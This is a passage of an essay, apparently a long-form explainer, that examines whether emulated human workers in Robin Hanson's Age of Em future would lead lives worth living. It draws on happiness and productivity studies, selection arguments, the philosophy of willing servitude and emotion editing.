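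Among moments when people felt equally relaxed, working lowered their happiness by less than one point, which is encouraging for Hanson. This suggests that most of the unpleasantness of work comes from stress, though feeling relaxed and feeling happy overlap so much that the comparison may hide some of the harm. An emulation might enjoy a calm job nearly as much as its time off, but probably not a job where it expects to be deleted if it falls behind.

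We can also judge a working life by overall satisfaction instead of mood. Bryson and MacKerron note that people with jobs are more satisfied with their lives, and that those who lose their jobs don't recover their satisfaction until they find another. The two measures would differ sharply for Alexander's workers, who remember holidays. Such a copy might rate its life as a whole nine out of ten, even though it has worked every moment since it was made.

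### What could push such a life below neutral

Long hours alone probably wouldn't push a life below neutral, unless most ordinary British working days are already below it. Company could matter more. In Bryson and MacKerron's data, people who were chatting while they worked were about as happy as people who weren't working. This was true of none of the other nine activities that people most often combined with work. Barrington-Leigh, who co-wrote the study of small-scale societies, says in a McGill University statement that relationships are "enormously powerful determinants of how we see our lives".

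Emulations can talk easily only to others running at a similar speed. Alexander imagines one who is dating a nightclub singer when his employer moves him to a job at ten thousand times human speed. The nightclub runs her at a hundred times human speed. If she takes one of her minutes to answer a question, he experiences a wait of an hour and forty minutes. Moving one member of a group of friends to a faster job could leave that worker almost as isolated as a prisoner.

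Control over one's work seems to help too. Bryson and MacKerron found that work lowered happiness about half as much at home as in the workplace. That comparison could mislead because people choose when to work from home, but Bryson and MacKerron also cite an experiment in which a firm randomly assigned workers to home or office. Those at home were more satisfied, got more done and were less likely to quit. Giving emulations a virtual home to work in would cost an employer very little.

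An emulation's freedom to quit matters more than its choice of office. Even a few dollars of savings could pay for retirement at a slow running speed, so a worker who was free to retire could refuse any job that felt worse. If the employer controls the worker's file and won't release it, nothing stops the job from getting worse, and Caplan expects such employers to use pain.

An emulation's financial security would depend partly on its clan, the group of copies made from the same person. Members could pool their savings and support anyone who lost a job, much as families do. But copies of one surgeon all have the same skills, so a program that replaces one may replace them all in the same week, leaving none with anything to spare for the others.

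Finally, it matters how the life ends. Alexander suggests that thousands of copies might pool their retirement savings and then let all but one of them, chosen at random, disappear, so that only the winner gets the comfortable retirement Hanson describes. Hanson says emulations needn't face "sudden unexpected death", but that doesn't help the losers, who know exactly when the draw is. Some might mind disappearing no more than we mind falling asleep. For those who do mind, the fear takes up a larger share of a short life. Ten minutes of dread would be a sixth of the life of a copy made for an hour's work, but a negligible part of a century-long life.

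## Would competition select for contentment or only for output?

A lender is repaid from what a copy earns, so the copy's feelings matter to the lender only if they affect its work. Suppose the computer needed to run an emulated lawyer rents for 100 a year. A cheerful lawyer can draft 100 contracts in that time, while an anxious one can draft 103. Lenders keep funding copies of the anxious lawyer until the growing supply pushes the price of a contract down to about 0.97, when her copies just cover their rent. A copy of the cheerful lawyer then earns only 97, so nobody will pay to run one. A 3 per cent difference in output has removed cheerful people from the trade without anyone intending it.

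If cheerful people worked faster, the same process would fill the trade with them. If mood made no difference to output, lenders would ignore it, and the workers would be about as happy as their originals. Competition could leave workers who are cheerful, indifferent, or driven and unhappy, depending on which state of mind produces most. If software that feels nothing produces more than any of them, competition could leave no one who feels anything.

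Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging whether efficient workers would be happy by imagining ourselves in their place. Owners could adjust an emulation's mood directly, so it would have whatever mood earned them the most. In surveys, most people call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", which might suggest that moderate happiness was useful to hunter-gatherers, but it may not be useful in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly as an advertisement, because a cheerful person looks healthy and well liked, which attracts friends. In that case people are more cheerful than their work requires, and an employer might do better with workers who fixate anxiously on avoiding mistakes.

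Bostrom imagines a worker running on a steep treadmill who won't get another break until she dies in 49 years. He also says the era could be close to paradise if people work best in a state of "joyful eagerness". He doesn't claim to know which is more likely, but economists have measured how mood affects the work people do now.

### Do happier people get more done?

In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), Oswald, Proto and Sgroi ran three kinds of experiment in which they made randomly chosen people happier, then paid them by the piece for work such as adding up numbers. The happier people got about 12 per cent more done. In a fourth study, people who had suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family were less happy and less productive. That result is harder to interpret, since grief can harm concentration as well as mood.

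Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether happiness improves work or good work makes people happy. Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, used the British weather to separate the two effects. They followed 1,793 telesales workers at 11 BT call centres and asked them each week how happy they felt. Gloomy weather lowered the workers' mood, especially in buildings with many windows, but had little effect on who was calling, because each centre took calls from all over the country. Comparing the centres therefore let the researchers estimate the effect of mood alone on sales.

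A one-point rise in sales workers' happiness on a 0–10 scale led to about three more sales a week, on top of the usual 25. They mostly did this by persuading more callers to buy, and they didn't take fewer breaks or work longer. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023) puts the gain at close to 20 per cent for complicated sales and negotiations, but Bellet and colleagues found almost no gain for routine order-taking.

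A similar American study found the opposite. Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity*, studied 2,720 workers at nine call centres, who could report their mood each day on a five-step scale from "frustrated" to "unstoppable". To isolate the effect of mood, they used local rain and the local sports team's result the day before, which shift mood without affecting the flow of calls. When mood rose by one step, workers took about one fewer call per hour, against an average of seven. They spent more time off the phone, while their calls were no longer than before and their customers were no more satisfied.

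How workers were paid may explain the difference. Most of the American workers earned a fixed hourly wage, and a good mood reduced their output the most. It reduced output less among those who earned some commission, and seemed to raise it among those who earned mostly commission. At BT, 70 per cent of workers received a large performance bonus. But the size of the American effect is doubtful. Rain lowered mood by only 0.037 of a step, so the estimate for a whole step extrapolates from a change about 27 times smaller.

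An emulation that pays its own rent and keeps the rest is much like a worker on commission, so these studies suggest that competition would favour good moods in such workers. An emulation whose owner takes everything it earns has less reason to put a good mood to use. Competition might also sort by type of job, filling sales and negotiation with cheerful people and leaving routine clerical work to glum ones. In the lawyers' example, a gap of only 3 per cent was enough, so an effect anywhere near 12 per cent would quickly decide who got copied.

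All this evidence is about temporary moods, however. BT's workers sold more in their happier weeks, but that doesn't show whether someone who is always happy sells more than someone who never is.

### Happiness that resets

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, offer a reason why changes in happiness tend not to last. In their model, happiness is a measuring tool that helps people choose by making the better option feel better. But feelings have a limited range, and people can't notice very small differences in them, so the tool works best when its range covers the options available.

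Suppose a farmer's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can't notice a difference of less than one point. She must choose between a field that yields 500 baskets of grain and one that yields 520. If her scale covers every harvest from 0 to 1,000 baskets, the fields differ by only 0.2 points and she can't tell which is better. If it covers only 460 to 560, they score 4 and 6, so she can tell. Evolution would therefore favour a scale that moves as the farmer's prospects change. Her past harvests and her neighbours' harvests help show what she can expect, which is why people get used to what they have and compare themselves with others. Good news lifts her mood for a while, but then her expectations catch up and her happiness returns to its long-term average.

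Emulations would inherit their originals' tendency to get used to their circumstances. An emulated surgeon who remembers her house by the sea would probably mind being poor less as her expectations fell. She would also get used to a virtual palace. If so, neither low pay nor cheap luxury would have much effect on workers' long-run happiness.

The model doesn't determine whether that long-run average is a happy one. The farmer would choose equally well if the two fields felt like −6 and −4 instead of 4 and 6, because only the gap between them affects her choice. If happiness only ranks options, selection for output would leave the workers with whatever average their originals had.

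Copying could also keep happiness from fading, because an employer can start every new copy from the same saved state. If good moods help sales, the employer could save a salesperson's state just after wonderful news. If each copy ran for only an hour, it would end before the mood wore off, so most of the sales force might be happier than any human can stay for long. But if fear produces better work, the employer could save a worker's state just after a fright.

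### Pain and threats

On Econlib, Caplan asks why owners wouldn't threaten emulations with the hardships Hanson says they could escape, such as hunger and pain, and sometimes carry out the threats to make them credible. Hanson had considered this in *The Age of Em*. He wrote that employers often used pain in the distant past, but that its "extreme rarity" today suggests it isn't much use in advanced industrial jobs, and so would rarely be useful with emulations.

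Caplan replies that employers today don't hurt their workers because the workers would quit. Where workers couldn't quit, as in the forced labour systems of Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany, their masters used pain freely. Skilled workers also worked in fear. Stalin's nuclear scientists expected to be shot if they failed to build a bomb, and Caplan says this motivated them powerfully.

Caplan is right that the habits of modern employers are weak evidence of how owners would treat captive workers. But his examples don't show that fear works better than decent treatment. American scientists had already built a bomb without any threat of execution. An owner who relies on pain also has to compete with owners who don't, and the BT results suggest that miserable workers would do badly at jobs that require charm or negotiation. Pain seems more likely to be profitable in dull work that is easy to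 measure. Owners could test this by running a thousand copies of the same worker under different treatments and keeping whichever produced most.

Employers might also find people who need no threats. Caplan himself expects them to copy "humble workaholics" with hardly any personal life. In 1994 Hanson thought that someone somewhere would probably use torture if it proved effective at changing emulations' values, though he suspected that ordinary people vary enough to make it unnecessary. An owner who can copy an enthusiast gains little by torturing anyone else, but this applies only to jobs for which an able enthusiast exists.

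### All work and no fun

Even willing workers might lead empty lives. In the scenario Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious, but they do nothing except drab, repetitive tasks that improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People enjoy jokes, games, art, friendship, sex and sport for their own sake, and Bostrom thinks much of life's meaning may depend on this. We have these tastes because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If they stop helping, competition could remove them.

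Competition might preserve wit, dancing and poetry if they helped emulations to show off their abilities. A peacock's tail is good evidence of fitness because only a fit bird can bear the burden, and these activities may be useful to humans in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that emulations would need such displays, since much display in nature serves to attract mates and emulations reproduce by copying. Emulations could also prove their qualities with less effort. A bank checks a borrower's accounts rather than judging him by his watch, and an auditor could inspect an emulation's software directly. Any display that did survive might not be worth having. Bostrom mentions the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, whose chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

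Emulations would begin with human tastes, however, and would lose them only if people without those tastes earned more. Such people may be hard to find. If one person in a million is able enough for a job, one in a thousand has no interest in fun, and the two traits are unrelated, only about eight people alive today have both. Their rarity is weak protection, because lenders need to find only one of them. Long-lived emulations would keep any fun that improves their work enough to make up for the time it takes, as some evenings off do, but an employer has no need to give a short-lived copy time to recover.

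People who like fun could live on their savings without declining in number, even as the drudges multiplied. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the drudges would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He sees global coordination as the only remedy, since any one country that protected leisure would fall behind the others.

### Workers who feel nothing

Bostrom's other scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins when engineers learn to separate the parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more and spread. An emulation might start by paying a specialised module to do its accounts, then hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to run its affairs. Emulations that prefer to do these things themselves may enjoy it, as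 some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they work less efficiently and lose out to those that outsource.

Competition may eventually leave no minds that can feel anything. A company can be large, clever and rich without being conscious, and we care about it only because of the people it serves. An economy made up entirely of such entities would be what Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society".

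The scenario depends on the modules working well separately. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might need to fit a particular language module, and that both might need to fit a particular executive module, in which case a complete human-like mind might still be the most efficient option. He sees no good reason to count on this. Human brains had to develop in separate skulls and from living cells, while software can copy any part and send huge amounts of data between minds. It is also unclear when outsourcing would begin to remove consciousness, since people already use calculators for arithmetic without becoming less conscious.

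Tom West, a reader on Econlib, suggested keeping the intellect and removing the self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that engineers could cut out while leaving the rest of the brain working. West replied that anyone able to emulate a brain would surely understand it far better than we do, and would have any number of copies to experiment on. Hanson's answer is convincing for the first emulations, since engineers could make them without knowing how thinking works, but less so for later ones, because fast emulations could do centuries of brain research within a calendar year.

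Bostrom adds that pleasure and pain might disappear even without outsourcing, because a complex artificial mind may work better with an explicit list of goals than with feelings. He thinks unconscious workers are most likely when engineers design minds from scratch, since such minds could be very different from ours.

### Clans that sacrifice their members

Selection might also favour what Shulman calls *superorganisms*, clans whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. He thinks running every short task on a fresh copy in peak condition might multiply output several times. A superorganism could also teach a million copies, each in a different way, then copy the best student to make the next generation and delete the rest. It could delete copies before their loyalties drifted, and its members could keep an agreement not to flood the market with their labour without a court to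 enforce it. When everyone else earns barely enough to pay for hardware, even a modest advantage would let such clans outbid them for it.

People who would accept deletion may already exist. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who believes this might think of deletion as losing the memory of an evening, as long as a recent copy carries on. Others might accept deletion for something they value more than their own lives, much as soldiers go to war.

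In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values are hard to maintain. Teams and firms often command strong loyalty, but nations command less, and the world as a whole hardly any. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. A clan that keeps returning to a single template would therefore lose to specialists. Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains more easily. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, whether or not they are devoted to their clan.

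Hanson's reply is a good reason to doubt that a few superorganisms would take over the world. It makes less difference to what life would be like for a short-lived copy, because he too expects selection to change how people feel about being deleted. In 1994 he predicted that the emulations who prospered would be those who thought deletion not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Contracts might even be harsher in one respect, since they would bind a copy that had changed its mind. But a copy that dreads deletion probably gets less done than one that works calmly to the end, so employers would have a reason to choose people who don't dread it.

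## If the workers are glad to exist, does that settle it?

Even if nearly all the workers in Hanson's cities told us they wanted to go on living, we might learn very little about their welfare. In a post about "unhappy life-loving uploads" ("upload" is another word for an emulation), Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford, worried that competition would favour minds that want to live however they feel. Nearly every worker would then want to live, whether its life was good or bad. Hanson would find the workers' answers encouraging. Replying to Armstrong in an online discussion, he said that adding trillions of emulations "with lives worth living" to the existing human population "sounds good to me".

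Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical human in history had a life not worth living. If so, he said, Armstrong must see himself as a rare exception, and might wonder whether his own existence justified all his ancestors' suffering. Armstrong answered that he would rather those lives had been better than that there had been more of them. This avoids the question, since we can wish a life had gone better and still think it was worth having. But Hanson doesn't answer the objection either. If hungry, sick peasants wanted to live, that may be because their lives were worth living, or because evolution gave them a desire to live that didn't depend on how their lives were going.

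A person can want to go on living without thinking their life was worth creating. A translator who joined the discussion had a sweet husband, a lovely cat and no wish to die, but couldn't tell whether the good in the past 56 years outweighed the bad. If someone proposed making another person to live the same life, the translator would ask, "Why on earth would you want to do that?"

### How selection weakens testimony

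Imagine 1,000 workers. Nine hundred are responsive, meaning that they want to go on living only if their lives are going well. The other hundred are steadfast, and want to go on living whatever happens. Workers get jobs at random, and half the jobs give them a good life and half a bad one.

At the start, all 500 workers with good lives want to go on, and so do the 50 steadfast workers with bad lives. A worker that tells us it wants to live therefore has a 500 in 550 chance, or 91 per cent, of having a good life. Before we asked, the chance was 50 per cent, so the answer is strong evidence that its life is good.

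The 450 responsive workers in bad jobs then give up, and lenders replace them with copies of the workers who remain. Everyone gets a new job at random. Each time this happens, half the responsive workers drop out and none of the steadfast ones do.

| | Steadfast workers | Want to live, good life | Want to live, bad life | Chance that a worker who wants to live has a good life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
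| At the start | 100 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| After three rounds | 471 | 500 | 235 | 68% |
| After six rounds | 877 | 500 | 438 | 53% |

After six rounds, 94 per cent of the workers want to live, up from 55 per cent. A survey would seem to show a great improvement, although the jobs are just as bad as before. Bostrom makes a similar point about the record of evolution. If we would see the same evidence whichever hypothesis was true, that evidence can't support either of them.

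The workers may still be happy, but we have to judge that from other evidence, such as what their jobs are like. If nine jobs in ten gave workers a good life, nine steadfast workers in ten would have one. The example also assumes that miserable workers produce as much as happy ones. If misery lowers output, as the British call-centre study suggests it does in sales, employers would have a reason to improve the bad jobs.

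Our own testimony has a similar weakness, because evolution favoured ancestors who wanted to stay alive. But people in severe and lasting misery do sometimes stop wanting to live, so a person's wish to live is still some evidence that their life is worth living. The first emulations would be copies of humans, so the same would be true of them at first. Their testimony would become less reliable as lenders kept replacing those who gave up.

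Some readers suggested checking whether emulations want more copies of themselves or want to run faster. This test has the same flaw, because minds that want copies would spread regardless of how they felt. A more useful test would be to run two copies of one worker, one in a pleasant job and one in a harsh job, and ask both whether they want to go on. If they always say yes, we learn nothing about either job from their answers.

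Hanson's safeguard is to let workers end their lives. In a mailing-list message, *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, Hanson (2000) wrote that he wanted to create more lives worth living, even very poor ones, but not a life that would rather commit suicide than continue. Another member asked how he could know whether a life would be worth living before creating it. Hanson replied that the freedom to commit suicide would limit the harm, though not eliminate it, and that someone thinking of being copied can at least ask whether "I" would find life worth living if very poor. This safeguard works for responsive workers, but a steadfast worker would never use it, even in a dreadful job.

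### Wanting and liking

In an ordinary brain, wanting something and enjoying it mostly go together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that they depend on partly separate systems. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do, so researchers can tell from a rat's face how much it likes a taste. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in some rats' brains. The rats no longer wanted to eat and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar.

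The reverse can happen too. Electrically stimulating certain parts of rats' brains makes them eat eagerly, but their faces show no more pleasure than before. Berridge's laboratory later used laser pulses in the brain to make rats keep returning to a metal rod that gave them electric shocks.

Even without electrodes, people sometimes choose things they expect to enjoy less. In a 2015 post on Econlib, Caplan discusses surveys in which people said they would choose money over sleep, and a useful internship over an interesting one, even though they expected to be less happy. Most respondents would rather have been born in 1990 than in 1950, though some of them thought they would have been happier in 1950. Fewer preferred 1950 while thinking they would have been happier in 1990. Hanson had suggested that people claim they would be happier doing whatever others approve of. Caplan replied that social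 pressure distorts what people say about their choices more than what they say about their feelings, and Hanson conceded the point. If Caplan is right, we would learn more by asking an emulation how its day felt than by asking whether it is glad to exist.

Lenders care only about output, and output depends directly on what a worker wants, so competition could produce workers who start every day eagerly and enjoy very little of it. This is less likely among the first emulations, because they would have ordinary human brains, and Berridge had to interfere with the rats' brains to get such extreme results.

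### Is contentment enough?

Suppose the workers really are content. One of them is an emulated lawyer who drafts contracts all day, enjoys it, and has no friends, hobbies or interests outside her work. Whether her life is going well for her depends on what welfare is.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over suffering. They would say that the lawyer has a good life, just as good as that of a poet who has many friends and feels the same amount of pleasure. They would also say that a steadfast worker in a miserable job has a bad life, however much it wants to continue.

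Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. The lawyer wants to draft contracts and spends all day drafting them, so she is doing well on this view too. The miserable worker is a harder case, because its strongest desire, to stay alive, is satisfied. A desire theorist can point out that it probably also wants the misery to stop. Many desire theorists count only what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. The lawyer's desire to draft contracts might pass that test, since she remembers her original's life and knows what an evening with friends is like.

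Others hold that some things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Their lists usually include friendship, love, knowledge, achievement and play. The lawyer has achievement and some knowledge, but lacks the rest. On an objective-list theory, her life is much worse than it feels to her, though it could still be above the neutral level if her achievements count for enough.

Hanson thinks the workers' lives should count for a lot. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, he accuses Scott Alexander of seeing value only in leisure, sex and daydreaming. He finds this odd, because Alexander works full time as a psychiatrist and writes long essays. Hanson says most of the people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to see value in emulations who live the same way. He also expects emulations to keep more of ordinary life than Alexander fears, because a wandering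 mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and love and sex help people form useful relationships.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a life of work must be worthless. But we may admire a tireless surgeon for what she does for her patients and still think her own life would go better if she saw more of her children. Alexander also chooses what to write about, while a copy that drafts the same kind of contract as ten thousand others has less to be proud of.

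Such lists may not suit every mind. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that many of our moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. For example, friendship may matter much less to a mind that is never lonely. The emulated lawyer's mind is human, though, so a list based on human lives is probably a good guide for her, but a worse one for workers produced by many rounds of selection.

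### Learning to want less

People can also become content by giving up. In a fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. The fox no longer feels frustrated, but it would be strange to conclude that it has lost nothing.

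The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He wrote that hopelessly deprived people "train themselves to take pleasure in small mercies", which makes their lives bearable but also makes their deprivation look smaller than it is. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent. Fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did, although widows generally got less food and medical care.

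The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described village women in southern India who were badly malnourished and lacked reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme showed them that things could be different. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should judge how people are doing partly by what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy, getting an education, playing, and controlling their surroundings. Hanson's emulations would do very well on health, but a worker who runs on someone else's computer and spends nearly every hour working would do badly on play and control.

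Critics object that this approach encourages comfortable outsiders to overrule poor people about their own lives. It can also exaggerate how far people adapt. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people living in poverty don't share the romantic view of it that some outsiders hold. If most poor people still say poverty is bad, their circumstances haven't distorted their testimony much, and we should take it seriously when they say other parts of their lives are good.

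How far the criticism applies to an emulation depends on how it came to want so little. An emulated surgeon who misses her house by the sea, and gradually persuades herself that she never liked it much, is in the fox's position. But suppose a different emulation was copied from a rich surgeon who could have done anything when she formed her tastes, and who never cared for anything except surgery. The copy's contentment isn't resignation, so we have more reason to trust what she says about her own condition than what the widows of Bengal said about theirs.

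Selection can affect a population much as resignation affects a person. Workers come to want only what they can afford, because lenders stopped copying the people who wanted more. None of the contented copies has given anything up, so the objection would have to be that people who want more from life, and get it, would have better lives.

### Minds made to enjoy serving

Philosophers have debated whether it would be wrong to create contented workers on purpose, usually with robots in mind. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that it could be permissible. He imagines a robot with human-level intelligence, designed to love the look and smell of clean clothes, that arrives at your home hoping to do laundry. Petersen agrees that slavery is wrong, but thinks slavery means forcing someone to work against their will, and nobody forces this robot. We don't wrong a retriever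 by letting it fetch a stick, and it isn't obvious that we would wrong it if it became much cleverer and still loved fetching.

Petersen sets two limits. He thinks it would be wrong to alter the desires of someone who already exists to make them servile, and that a robot that reasons itself out of its love of laundry must be free to leave.

The usual objection is that if we may create such robots, we may also create people who love drudgery, like the lower castes in *Brave New World*. Petersen replies that it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with creating such people. Followers of Kant object to using people merely as a means to someone else's ends. But if the laundry lover can make its own choices, doing laundry is one of its own ends, and if it can't, it is no more wronged than a washing machine. Followers of Aristotle can object that drudgery keeps human beings from flourishing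 in the way natural to them. Petersen answers that robots have no such nature. But emulations have human minds, so an Aristotelian could accept his answer about robots and still object to a city of emulated lawyers with no life outside work.

The remaining objection is John Stuart Mill's view that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Petersen accepts that we shouldn't turn a possible Socrates into a fool. But he argues that adding a happy fool to the world is different, because it doesn't take away a Socrates, and we don't think the world gets worse each time a dolphin is born. He admits that this step leads towards the Repugnant Conclusion, and says he has no solution to it.

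In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry most about human-level minds designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. They want such minds to be free to explore values beyond those we give them. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) explains their argument that a mind willing to give up its existence to satisfy somebody's trivial wish fails to recognise that it matters as much as anyone else. A short-lived copy that happily accepts deletion after an hour's clerical work seems to fail in much the same way, unless it thinks of deletion as losing an hour's memory.

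Bales goes further, arguing that creating willing servants harms their autonomy even if they are joyful, free to leave, and never asked to die. His main example is a mind that wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. All its goals depend on someone else's, so it hardly governs itself. He compares it to a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers and invites only the guests he likes. Bales also thinks the origin of a desire matters. He borrows a story about Ann, a hard-working graduate student, and Beth, who is much more relaxed until the dean hypnotises her into being just like Ann. Only Ann's desires are really her own, even though Beth now has the same ones.

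A copied surgeon is more like Ann. Her original came to love surgery during an ordinary life, and she wants her patients to recover whether or not her employer cares. The argument gets stronger with each round of selection. If lenders keep choosing the most obedient copy of the most obedient copy, the workers eventually have their desires because those desires suit the lenders, which is what Bales objects to. The argument gets stronger still if engineers intervene directly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation whose makers induce stress or fear whenever she has unwelcome thoughts, until she stops having them. They also give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. She ends up deeply holding the values they chose, and those values feel authentic to her, so she would sincerely tell an interviewer that they were her own.

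Petersen's supporters can reply that a willing servant isn't worse off for having been created, since otherwise it wouldn't exist. Bales answers with a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. But the case shows only that the couple act wrongly, not that the child's life isn't worth living. Autonomy affects whether the emulations' world is a good outcome mainly if it is a central part of a good life, as Bales also believes. In that case, a contented worker without autonomy has lower welfare than her contentment suggests, though perhaps still positive.

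Whether it is wrong to create such workers is a separate question from whether it should be illegal. The philosopher Chomanski thinks that creating artificial servants with the moral status of people may well be immoral, but that the criminal law shouldn't forbid it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

### Whose values should judge?

Hanson thinks people are too quick to condemn his emulations. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he compares us to parents thinking of disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. The parents should first study the child's life and ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their core values or just an opinion they picked up. Foragers often despised farming life, and farmers despised industrial life. We would have advised them to look closely before disowning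 their descendants, and Hanson thinks we should do the same. He asks readers to find out what emulations enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of us. If readers still want to disown them after that, he says, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

In his *Book Review*, Alexander accepts that our ancestors would have been horrified by us, and that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day. He asks whether we can still defend "my provincial arbitrary values" while knowing they are provincial. People who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will believe irritate him, because he thinks they are only imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. He mentions a science-fiction story set in a pleasant future where rape is legal and people regard opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were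 furious with the author, which suggests that they didn't approve of every possible future.

Hanson's advice is useful but limited. Someone who spent a month among emulations might discover jokes, friendships and ambitions that an outsider would never have guessed at. But the residents of almost any society will approve of it if it has lasted long enough to select or train people who fit in, so their approval is weak evidence that the society is good. Visitors should give more weight to the residents' reasons, and to whether they can describe what they have given up.

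Alexander also concedes more than he needs to by calling his values arbitrary. A visitor who says that the workers are lonely and would be happier with friends is making a claim about the workers, which can be true whatever century the visitor comes from.

Hanson suggested that Armstrong most wanted people very much like himself to keep dominating the future. Armstrong replied that he would eagerly accept a future without mathematicians, men, academics, white people or any copy of himself if that would avoid the Malthusian one. He wanted plenty of change towards more excitement, freedom and fun, but objected to a world with little individual choice, a lot of death and possibly a lot of pain.

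## Could editing emotions make poor lives good?

Engineers who can't raise an emulated worker's wage might still be able to change how she feels. *Affect editing* means changing an emulation directly so that it feels better or worse in the same circumstances. An edited lawyer would draft the same contracts on the same rented computer for the same pay, but she would enjoy work she used to find tedious.

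Peter McCluskey suggested something like this in 2009 on his Bayesian Investor Blog, after reading some of Hanson's posts about Malthusian futures. He saw no reason to accept the assumption that makes such futures sound grim, which is that each mind's life gets worse when minds multiply until resources run short. Scarcity hurts us because evolution made creatures suffer when they have less than they evolved to use. Someone designing a software mind could make it very happy with its computing time, even if it had barely enough to keep running. Its welfare could then be high even though competition would still hold its income near the cost of its hardware.

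But he added that if the supply of matter limits the number of minds, builders still have to choose between making more minds and giving each one more atoms. A larger mind might be happier than even the most contented small one. So editing emotions might remove the misery of crowding, but the most crowded world still might not be the best one.

### Keeping feelings useful

A lawyer who felt wonderful whatever happened would have little reason to finish a contract or correct a mistake in it. The British philosopher David Pearce suggests a solution in *Population Ethics, Aggregate Welfare, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (BLTC, 2007). He sets aside *wireheading*, the constant direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, as evolutionarily unstable. He would instead let feelings vary between degrees of well-being, so that a setback feels less good than a success but still feels good. On his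 website, HedWeb (2026), he compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasurable throughout. The abstract of one of his talks on HedWeb calls such feelings "information-sensitive gradients of bliss".

Pearce imagines thousands of billions of living brains kept in vats and sharing a virtual world. He is wary of uploading, which he calls "a potential recipe for zombies". But if emulations can feel anything, his idea should apply to them too.

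Suppose a lawyer's feelings run from −5, when she finds a serious mistake, to +5, when a client signs. An engineer adds 6 to every feeling, so they now run from +1 to +11. The gaps between her feelings don't change, so in Rayo and Becker's model she will make the same choices as before.

This assumes that her brain can produce feelings above +5. If it can't, the engineer has to compress the whole range to between +1 and +5. A two-point difference then shrinks to less than one, and she may no longer notice it. She would still care about losing a client, but perhaps not about a misplaced comma.

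Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst torments. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can destroy an animal's whole future, while no single meal or mating matters nearly as much per second. They admit that this is speculative, and they expect such pleasures to be easier to create in minds designed from scratch than in human ones.

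A critic debating Pearce on Pairagraph objects that unpleasant feelings are far more useful for survival than pleasant ones, because they stop us touching hot stoves and trusting sociopaths. Nobody has tested whether a dip from great to mild pleasure would make someone drop a hot pan quickly enough, although some people do feel very little pain.

### People who feel little pain

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a 66-year-old woman who needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful thumb operation. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced her hip, which was badly worn but had never hurt. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow".

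She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and the researchers found her talkative, happy and optimistic. But she had scars on her arms and hands, and she often didn't notice a burn until she smelled burning flesh. She had also long tended to forget words mid-sentence.

The researchers traced all this to two genetic changes. One is common and weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA called FAAH-OUT. The woman had about 70 per cent more anandamide in her blood than did four people tested for comparison. Her son inherited only the deletion and is less sensitive to pain than most people, but more sensitive than she is.

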